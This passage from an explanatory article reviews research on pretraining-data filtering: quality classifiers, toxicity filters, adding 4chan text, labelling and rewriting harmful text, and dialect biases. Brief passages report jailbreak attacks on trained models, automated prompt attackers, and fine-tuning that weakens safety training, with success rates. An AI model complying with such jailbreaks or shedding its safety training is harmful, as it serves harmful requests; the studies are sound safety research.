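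A small model then learned to predict the grades and scored all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages with a rounded score of at least 3 reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Training on the remaining pages raised models' scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A lower or higher minimum score gave a worse balance between performance on tests like these and on tests like HellaSwag.

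Good writing under this standard resembles a textbook. An explanation of Lutheran beliefs would probably pass, but a Lutheran prayer or an argument between two Lutherans probably wouldn't.

DCLM is a public project in which teams compare ways of filtering the same pool of Common Crawl text. Its own filter uses fastText, a fast classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. The filter's examples of good text are mostly conversations with GPT-4, along with answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It therefore favours pages that sound like helpful answers to questions. This gives an existing assistant some influence over a new model's pretraining corpus, even when people wrote every page in it.

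### How a filter reweights viewpoints

None of these filters checks which side a page takes. They can still change the balance of views, because people who disagree often also write differently. For any group of pages,

new share = old share × (the group's keep rate ÷ the overall keep rate)

where a keep rate is the fraction of text that survives the filter. The quantity in brackets is the group's amplification factor. A factor of 2 means that the group's share of the corpus doubles.

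In the earlier example, community A supplied 6% of a corpus and answered "agree" with probability 0.2, while B supplied 3% and answered "agree" with probability 0.8. Suppose a filter keeps 30% of A's text and 60% of B's, perhaps because B's members write longer and tidier posts. The text left from each community equals 1.8% of the original corpus, so the two now have equal weight. The probability of "agree" for the neutral prompt therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.50, as it did when B's share doubled.

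The two communities end up with equal shares whatever the overall keep rate, because that rate divides both shares. If the filter keeps 30% of the whole corpus, A stays at 6% and B doubles to 6%. If it keeps 60%, A halves to 3% and B stays at 3%.

A filter can also change the balance of opinion within a community. If members of A who agree tend to write essays and those who disagree tend to write one-line comments, a filter might keep the essays at twice the rate of the comments. The rate of "agree" within A would then rise from 0.2 to 0.33, even if A's share of the corpus stayed the same.

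### Measured shifts in topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues measured amplification for two of these filters. They scored their cleaned crawl of 200 billion tokens with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers and kept the 30 billion tokens each classifier scored highest, or about 15%. Since both selections are equally strict, the differences between them come from what each classifier scores highly. The released FineWeb-Edu and DCLM corpora use different source text and cut-offs, so their shares will differ somewhat. Amplification factors are in brackets in the table.

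| Topic or format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% (1.7) | 5.7% (1.2) |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.1) | 12.4% (1.6) |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% (0.3) | 4.4% (0.9) |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% (0.2) | 8.8% (1.1) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (2.2) | 7.6% (1.2) |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.0) |
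| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% (0.7) | 26.0% (1.1) |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% (0.7) | 3.9% (0.4) |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.2) | 6.9% (1.9) |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept 15% of the text overall, so a subject's share could grow even if most of its text was dropped. Multiplying that 15% by the factor by which a subject's share changed gives the fraction of its text that was kept. Religion's share grew by 70%, but the classifier still dropped about three-quarters of the religious text. It kept over half of the text on science and technology but only 4% of the text on social life.

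Before filtering, there was as much text on religion as on social life. After filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, there was six times as much. If a question about marriage, asked without context, were equally typical of both topics and of no others, then by the mixture formula religious pages would have 50% of the weight in the model's answer before filtering, 86% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu, and 56% after filtering with the DCLM classifier. This calculation is only illustrative, since many pages about religion are not by believers, and real questions draw on more than two topics.

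The kind of religious text may change too. Penedo and colleagues found that religious words in FineWeb tended to occur with words about dating, as in "christian dating" and "jewish singles". These associations were weaker in FineWeb-Edu, where word pairings overall were closer to what one would expect from texts on history and health.

The two filters push political writing in different directions. With the DCLM classifier, the share of text about politics grew by more than half while the share from news articles shrank by more than half, so more of the political text presumably comes from blogs, essays and comments. Comment sections and news articles had similar shares before filtering. Afterwards, comment sections had about three times the share of news articles with the DCLM classifier, and about a third less than news articles with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. DCLM's reference text may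 explain this, since it includes Reddit answers, which are a kind of comment.

FineWeb-Edu's politics factor of 1.1 covers all political writing together. The filter could have kept left-wing and right-wing writing at very different rates and still left the total almost unchanged. WebOrganizer, the tool behind these figures, doesn't label viewpoints, so the figures don't show which political writing survived.

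### Whether "quality" requires these shifts

Other results by Wettig and colleagues suggest that a more capable model doesn't require the extra religious text. Like Olmo 3's developers, they used tiny models to predict which proportions of topics and formats would give the best test results, here on MMLU and HellaSwag. The best topic mix for the two tests together contained only 3.2% religion, less than the unfiltered crawl. When the team imposed the best topic and format proportions and used the FineWeb-Edu classifier only to choose pages within each category, the average score over nine tests rose from 54.2 to 56.2.

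The best mix also depends on the test. For MMLU alone, the search raised science and technology from 4.1% of the corpus to 26.3% and cut home and hobbies from 5.9% to 1.1%. For HellaSwag alone, it cut science and technology to 2.3% and raised home and hobbies to 16.5%. So when people say one corpus has higher quality than another, they usually mean that the first corpus is better suited to a particular set of tests.

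Wettig and colleagues then asked how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They took the topic and format shares that each classifier had produced, which they call its implicit domain mixture, and matched those shares using random pages from the cleaned crawl. Pages within a category, such as political comment threads, no longer had to score well. They trained a model of about a billion parameters on each version of the data.

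| Training text | Average test score | Perplexity on the original crawl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pages from the cleaned crawl | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's selection | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| DCLM's selection | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| Random pages in DCLM's proportions | 52.8 | 12.5 |

Matching the proportions alone recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain in test scores but only 35% of DCLM's. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit seems to come from having more science, health and reference writing, while most of DCLM's seems to come from which pages it picks within each category. A table of topic shares therefore leaves out much of what DCLM's filter does. These percentages are rough because the gains are small. If the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's proportions had scored 0.3 points lower, the 84% would have been 73%.

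The last column shows how well each model predicts ordinary pages from the crawl (lower is better). Here, FineWeb-Edu's category proportions account for only about a third of the filter's effect, and DCLM's for about a fifth. Both filters therefore also change the text within each category a great deal, even where this adds little to test scores. Any effect on viewpoints could come from these changes within categories, which nobody has yet broken down by opinion. The experiment measured test scores and prediction, but not the models' values.

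Developers can limit a filter's effect on the mix of topics by ranking pages within each topic and setting the topic shares separately, as Olmo 3's developers did. The filter then can't replace entertainment pages with science pages, but it can still change which religious or political pages remain.

### Writing style as a reason for rejection

If a filter rewards style, the same content should score differently when it is rewritten in a different style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested this on 100,000 FineWeb pages. A language model rewrote each page in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas examined.

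According to the paper's summary, about 7% of pages went from failing the cutoff score of 3 to passing it. In the detailed results, the figure is 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 7% for a similar Nvidia filter. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text.

The rewriting may have made muddled pages clearer as well as changing their style, and the grading prompt explicitly penalises disorganised writing. Automatic rewriting also introduces some errors. Still, the result supports the assumption in the two-community example that people's writing can be left out of a corpus because of how they write. An argument against a new road is more likely to reach the model in an encyclopedia-style summary than in the angry post where it first appeared.

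Part of the problem is the language model that supplied the grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to grade 100 pages using the same instructions, with three students per page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages.

Developers now rewrite training text as well as filter it. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues combined several classifiers and had language models rephrase web text, partly because filters that discard 90% of a crawl leave too little for the longest training runs. Rephrasing can keep the content of pages that a strict filter would reject, but it presumably replaces much of their style with that of the rephrasing model.

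### Traces of the filter in the model

Changes in the corpus affect how well a model predicts different kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues compared otherwise identical models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model was worse at predicting Reddit posts (perplexity of 29.9 against 23.8), better at predicting scientific preprints (23.4 against 32.3), and slightly better at predicting Wikipedia's articles about religion (11.3 against 12.6). This is causal evidence about familiarity with certain kinds of writing, but a model can predict religious articles well without favouring religious answers.

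The filters also leave traces in what a model writes, which Mansour and Heckel call fingerprints. Their classifier identified the right corpus for 88% of passages from C4 and FineWeb, compared with 63% for two machine learning researchers. It was still right 80% of the time after a language model freely reworded the passages. More heavily filtered corpora are easier to recognise. The classifier was right 94% of the time when choosing among FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and C4.

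Mansour and Heckel then generated text with models trained on these corpora. A classifier trained only on the original corpora could identify which one each model had learned from. For a model trained on several sources, the classifier could estimate their proportions from its output. They called these traces "biases" in an earlier version of the paper, but dropped the word because readers might take it to mean social prejudice. They didn't test what opinions the generated text expressed.

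## What toxicity filters remove and what the model then lacks

A quality filter can keep a page full of insults if the sentences are well written. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that the most toxic documents in C4 and the Pile had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones. The Pile's books stood out for profanity and sexual content but also had some of the highest quality scores. Developers who don't want a model to imitate such language therefore filter it out separately, usually with a list of banned words or a classifier.

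### Word lists and classifiers

C4's filter removes any page that contains a banned word. For example, it would remove a breastfeeding guide that uses the word "nipple" once but keep a rant that calls immigrants a disease without using a banned word.

The rule removes any document that contains a word on the banned list, so it is more likely to remove long documents. If each thousand words of harmless prose has a 1% chance of containing a banned word, a 500-word page has a 0.5% chance of removal and a 100,000-word novel has a 63% chance. Longpre and colleagues found that the list removed 21% of the data from a version of C4 built without it, and 29% of the Pile, which includes many books.

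A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which documents are dropped. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It was trained on online forum comments that people had labelled for obscenity, insults, threats and hostility towards identity groups. Its scores run from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and its documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. That range leaves developers a lot of discretion, since a threshold of 0.9 removes 5% of C4 and one of 0.3 removes 39%.

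Classifiers can take context into account, but they still make mistakes. To take another invented example, a charity's page on bullying might well score above the threshold because it mostly quotes insults that teenagers received. Longpre and colleagues note that Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects the norms of the people who labelled its training data. Its errors also affect some dialects and social groups more than others.

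Researchers have used Perspective to score models' output as well as to filter text. The service will close after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Most of the toxicity scores in this section come from Perspective, so nobody will be able to repeat those measurements exactly once it closes. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for how the field measures toxicity.

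### What filtered models lose

Longpre and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of several filtered versions of C4. They measured toxic output by giving the models prompts and counting the continuations that Perspective scored as highly toxic. Some of the prompts were designed to draw out prejudice about gender, race and religion. To test how well the models recognised toxic text, they trained each one further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and tested it on new examples. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

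| Filter | Data left | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4's word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Removal of the least toxic pages | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
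| Strictest quality filter | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% |

Stricter toxicity filtering made models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it, and the same happened when the pretraining data was the Pile. The loss of recognition was small on average but concentrated in the hardest cases. With a filtering threshold of 0.3, scores fell by less than two points on two of the four recognition tests, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the latest round of DynaHate, a set of examples written to fool hate-speech detectors.

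The word list and the 0.5 threshold reduced recognition by the same amount, but the threshold reduced toxic output more. This favours the classifier, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because Perspective did both the filtering and the scoring. A Perspective filter should be particularly good at removing the kind of text that Perspective would later score as toxic.

Recognition probably weakened because models learn to recognise abuse by reading it. The loss of training data can't explain the change, because recognition improved when the least toxic 8% of the data was removed, and also when a quality filter removed more than half of the corpus. With the toxicity filter's threshold at 0.3, scores on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity fell by 2.7% on average, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may be due to the smaller corpus.

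Quality filtering increased both the toxic output of models and their recognition of toxic text. (One caption in the paper says recognition fell, but the numbers and the main text show a rise.) This may be partly because the filter favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, and books contain a lot of strong language. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6%. But removing the highest-quality pages of C4 increased it by 9.7%, so the researchers conclude that the quality score alone doesn't explain the result.

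Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers trained only one model per version. The paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by about 5% in toxic output. The 52% fall from strict toxicity filtering is far too large to be this kind of chance variation, but the rise of about 10% from quality filtering is less certain.

A later experiment tested whether a model's ability to recognize toxicity depends on toxic text or only on the informal style that often comes with it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) took OLMo 1B, a small open model whose corpus had already been filtered for toxicity, and reran the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining. They replaced about 5% of those tokens with Reddit posts that had failed the filter. The new model was better at separating toxic from harmless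 comments, but its own output was more toxic. Adding only the harmless sentences from the same kind of posts didn't improve recognition, so the ability seems to depend on the toxic sentences themselves.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Longpre and colleagues suggested that during pretraining, developers should care more about a model's ability to recognize toxicity than about its toxic output, since later methods can reduce toxic output. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger hypothesis that a model trained on more toxic text would end up less toxic after post-training, because it would have a clearer internal concept of toxicity to act on.

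Their argument starts from how a network stores concepts. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of the network's internal activity, so that activity further along the "toxicity" direction means more toxic text. A network has to represent more concepts than its space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. If toxicity shares much of its direction with some unrelated concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs that concept. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept,

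Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each *v* is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

Researchers measured entanglement in a toy network with four internal dimensions. Three simple generators each produced four sequences of training data, giving the network twelve "concepts" to represent. With *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. The average entanglement was about 0.8. When one generator supplied much less data than the others, its sequences were more entangled, and the difference shrank as the researchers added more of its data. By analogy, a filtered corpus with little toxic text might leave toxicity entangled with more common concepts.

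The main experiment used the Olmo-1B design. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive and extreme content, from 0 to 25% of the corpus in steps of five percentage points. The whole corpus ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mix, with different random seeds.

To examine the models' concept of toxicity, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate toxic from harmless statements in a dataset called ToxiGen. They trained one probe for each attention head, a component that draws information from earlier words. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002). Li and colleagues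 emphasize the most accurate heads more than this average, because the model trained on 4chan had more heads with unusually high accuracy.

Next they tried to reduce the models' toxicity. Their main method, inference-time intervention, or steering, leaves the parameters unchanged and shifts the activity of the 30 chosen heads away from toxicity by a fixed amount while the model writes. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful language, fine-tuning on instructions with answers, and training on preferences. Each cell of the table gives the number for clean C4 first, then the number for the corpus with 10% 4chan. Toxicity is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a lower loss means better prediction of ordinary web text.

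| Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
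| Preference training | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic with every treatment. Preference training is the treatment most relevant to chat assistants. It reduced the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, from 46 to 13, but barely changed the clean model's score.

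Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then more toxic as it rose further, though they remained less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to more specialised heads, which can be changed to steer the model with less damage to everything else. They don't explain why the trend reverses. Perhaps the model's tendency to write like 4chan eventually becomes too strong for a better concept of toxicity to offset.

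### How far the 4chan result extends

Comparing the models at equal steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering reduces its general ability more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives about the same loss as strong steering of the clean model (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is more convincing with weak steering and preference training, where it does better on both tests at nearly equal loss.

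The explanation is also less well supported than the result. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy network. In the larger model, the probes show that toxicity is somewhat easier to read from the model's activity, not that it overlaps less with other concepts. The models trained on more 4chan text also had more training text in total, and no comparison model got its extra text from a harmless forum. The Reddit experiment by Wang and colleagues partly provides that comparison, but only for recognition.

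Li and colleagues also attacked the models using an automated search for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The test adds little evidence, because a gap of this size could easily be chance with so few requests.

It is also unclear how the result applies to a realistic corpus. Only 2.3% of the unfiltered C4 data in Longpre and colleagues' study scored above 0.95 on Perspective, so switching off the toxicity filter won't produce a corpus comparable to one that is 10% 4chan. A smaller share may still help, since preference training worked better at 5% than at zero. But all of these models had about a billion parameters and were trained on a few tens of billions of tokens, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share for their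 own models by experiment. They also tested only one definition of toxicity, Perspective's.

They also didn't test what else the models learned. The 4chan posts came from the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, where people express political and racial views and insult each other. A model made more polite could score well on Perspective while still favouring the views it picked up from such text.

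For some subjects, a model can learn to handle harmful text without having read it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the corpora of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without individual medical words and phrases refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. When whole medical documents had been removed instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

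Rathi and Radford suggest that the refusal task is easy after word-level filtering because the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Most toxic sentences, however, consist of ordinary words, so a model can know every word in an insult and still not recognise it as one. If Rathi and Radford are right, the case for keeping harmful text is stronger for abuse than for technical information.

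### Labelling, masking and rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep toxic text while discouraging the model from imitating it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a toxicity classifier to put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence in 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. After training, the model started each piece of writing from the "good" marker. In terms of the mixture formula, the marker is a very strong cue about which kind of writer is speaking, so the model can learn from toxic writers without answering as one of them.

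The average toxicity score of the labelled model's samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Filtering out the toxic documents was also among the best methods for reducing toxicity, but the labelled model did better on tests of general ability. Both models became more toxic as an automated attacker refined its prompts, though much less so than an ordinary model.

Korbak and colleagues also tried ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the markers. This worked less well than using the markers throughout, even when fine-tuning used half of the training tokens. The result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding, since it suggests that preventing unwanted behavior works better than correcting it later. However, the experiment didn't test whether filtered or unfiltered models respond better to correction, and its models had only 124 million parameters.

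*IF-GUIDE* (2025) also supports prevention. Its method estimates which words in the training data contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. In the best cases, this left about a third as much toxicity as methods such as preference training did. So there is decent evidence that toxic text can be useful, but that training a model to reproduce it is a poor way to use it.

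Wang and colleagues separated these two effects. In one version of their experiment, the model read the toxic Reddit sentences but wasn't penalised for failing to predict them. It was still trained to predict the harmless sentences that followed, such as a calm reply to an insult, which is easier if it understands the insult. It recognised toxicity better than a model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way, and its output was much less toxic. The advantage remained after the researchers trained both models to follow instructions.

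In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined labelling with rewriting. They used classifiers to rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. They gave each model the usual safety training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. Finally, they counted how often each model complied with harmful requests.

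| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages rated 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worst, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its never having seen unsafe patterns. This agrees with Li and colleagues, and *Alignment Pretraining* describes its results on text about AI as consistent with both. The five-point gap is modest, though, and dropping every page rated above 0 is a much stricter filter than most developers use.

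The improvements lower in the table are harder to attribute to the harmful text itself. The refusals are dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, so the model in effect gets some assistant training before post-training. Adding a warning marker to harmful passages, and steering the model away from text likely to produce that marker, reduced compliance to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning.

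Rewriting also loses some information. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which rewrites toxic text before training, reports much less toxic models with slightly worse writing. Maini and colleagues give a clearer example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original caption describes the three Black victims and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that "some people in our country did very hurtful things to others". The opening of this dialogue condemns the lynchings and mentions racism, but leaves out the town, the date and the trade in souvenirs. A word list or a classifier might have removed the whole page. The rewriting model, Llama-3.1-8B, keeps the subject in the corpus but replaces a historical record with its own moral explanation, which the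 model trained on that corpus then learns from.

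## Which dialects and social groups the filters remove

Filters remove more of some groups' writing than others'. The differences are hard to measure because few web pages list their author's race, income or home town. Auditors have to guess these from dialect, or find collections of writing that include the author's location or self-description.

### Dialect and identity in C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without its list of banned words. They guessed each page's dialect using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, which links words to the racial make-up of the places people tweeted from. The model labels text as African American Language (AAL), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or "other". AAL is the rule-governed English that many Black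 Americans speak and write, with constructions such as "he be driving", which means that he drives regularly.

The word list removed 42% of the pages labelled African American Language (AAL) and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of the White-aligned pages. It removed about 8% of pages overall, so AAL's share of the pages fell to 63% of what it had been before filtering. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were White-aligned and 0.07% were AAL.

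The list originally kept rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a word list applies the same way no matter who is using the word.

Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the strongest association with removal. The researchers read a sample of removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore mostly removed the kinds of pages it was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. When the researchers grouped 100,000 removed pages by vocabulary, 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics, though some of those pages may also have been abusive.

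### How much AAL the corpora contain

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied the same dialect model to 12 open corpora, sampling the largest ones. The table lists some of the results.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
| --- | --- |
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
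| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

These shares of African American Language (AAL) documents are tiny for a variety that, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), has over 30 million speakers. FineWeb-Edu's educational filter seems to have cut the share by a factor of about 30. But filters can't be the whole explanation, since even RedPajama-v2 has fewer than two AAL documents in a thousand. Restoring everything C4's word list removed would raise that dataset's share only from 0.07% to 0.11%. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than filtering, because transcripts of everyday AAL conversation are rare online.

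The true shares may be even lower. Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 pages that the dialect model had labelled AAL. They found AAL features in 45% of the pages that the model gave a 50 to 60% probability of being AAL, and in only 23% of those it put above 90%. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

This weakens the 42% figure from Dodge and colleagues, since some of the "AAL" pages the word list removed were probably keyword lists that any developer would want to drop. But their conclusion has some independent support. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to look for 17 grammatical features of AAL, and all 17 became less frequent after word-list filtering. Their relative frequencies changed too. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he at home", was the most common feature before filtering but far less common afterwards.

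Much of the AAL that remains misrepresents its speakers. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 pages with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't look human-written, and the others included company social media posts such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". Some of these judgements may be wrong, because judges in an earlier study found 21% of genuine AAL texts unnatural or not human. About 12% of the AAL pages in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also rated a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

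The kind of African American Language (AAL) in a corpus may matter more than the amount. Under the mixture formula, a prompt written in AAL is a strong cue about who is writing, so the model's answer depends mostly on the AAL text in its corpus. If that text is largely lyrics, advertising and imitation, the model has few examples of how AAL speakers discuss rent or politics.

### Reference text from a narrow group of writers

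GPT-3's quality filter favored text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had shared. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined who produces such text. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. In an open copy of the collection of Reddit-linked pages, 1% of sites supply 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supply the most.

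The researchers rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they matched to census data by location. The filter gave each article a score between 0 and 1. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher on average. With other factors equal, the score was 0.069 higher in a wholly urban county than in a wholly rural one, and 0.01 higher each time the median home value doubled.

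Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools, but their effects add up. The regression predicts that an urban school will score about 0.125 higher than a rural one if it has four times as many students and is in an area where homes cost four times as much and the share of adults with degrees is 40 percentage points higher. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, an article that scores 0.425 has a 1.7% chance of being kept, twice the chance of one that scores 0.30.

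The share of Black students at a school had no significant effect, perhaps because student journalists tend to write in mainstream English whatever they speak at home. The audit is therefore evidence about class and geography rather than race. These factors are also hard to separate from politics. When Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the 2016 vote to the analysis, it strongly predicted lower scores, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer significant. They consider wealth and geography the more likely causes. Their sample is not representative, because it includes only schools that used one website template.

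An article's subject mattered more than any of these factors. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than pieces about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 0.05. Accuracy didn't seem to matter, since professional news articles scored about the same whether they came from reliable or unreliable outlets.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) linked text to its authors more directly. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to identify the owner's interests, country and, for individuals, occupation. Then they ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. For most filters, they looked at which groups had the largest share of their pages kept when only the top-scoring 10% of all pages were kept, and which had the largest share removed when the bottom 10% were removed.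 A filter that affected all occupations equally would keep or remove 10% of each occupation's pages.

| Reference text of the filter | Kept most often | Removed most often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3's mix | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
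| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

The filters seem to respond mainly to topic. Journalists write the kind of text that Reddit users share, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was small. The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. The researchers tested each filter separately, so the results don't show the combined effect of a pipeline. They also left out race and gender, which few "about" pages state.

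### Toxicity classifiers that misread dialect

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with the human-labeled data used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African American Language (AAL) often mistake it for rudeness. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common among the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

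In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained a model on heavily filtered text and scored its output for toxicity with Perspective. Of the passages that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring passages from strongly detoxified models to be harmless.

### Language identifiers that reject unusual English

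A language check can also remove pages before any quality or toxicity filter runs. C4's developers kept only pages that a language identifier scored as at least 99% likely to be English. Lucy and colleagues found that one common identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove the English-language pages of East Asian sites as those of Northern European sites.

Some of these pages contained paragraphs in Chinese or another language next to the English. In others, the identifier misidentified English text because of the names of people, products or places. Topic explains part of the gap, since many East Asian sites sell industrial equipment. But Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. The real gap may be larger, because the study left out pages that another identifier had scored as unlikely to be English. National wealth had no significant relationship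 with the scores.

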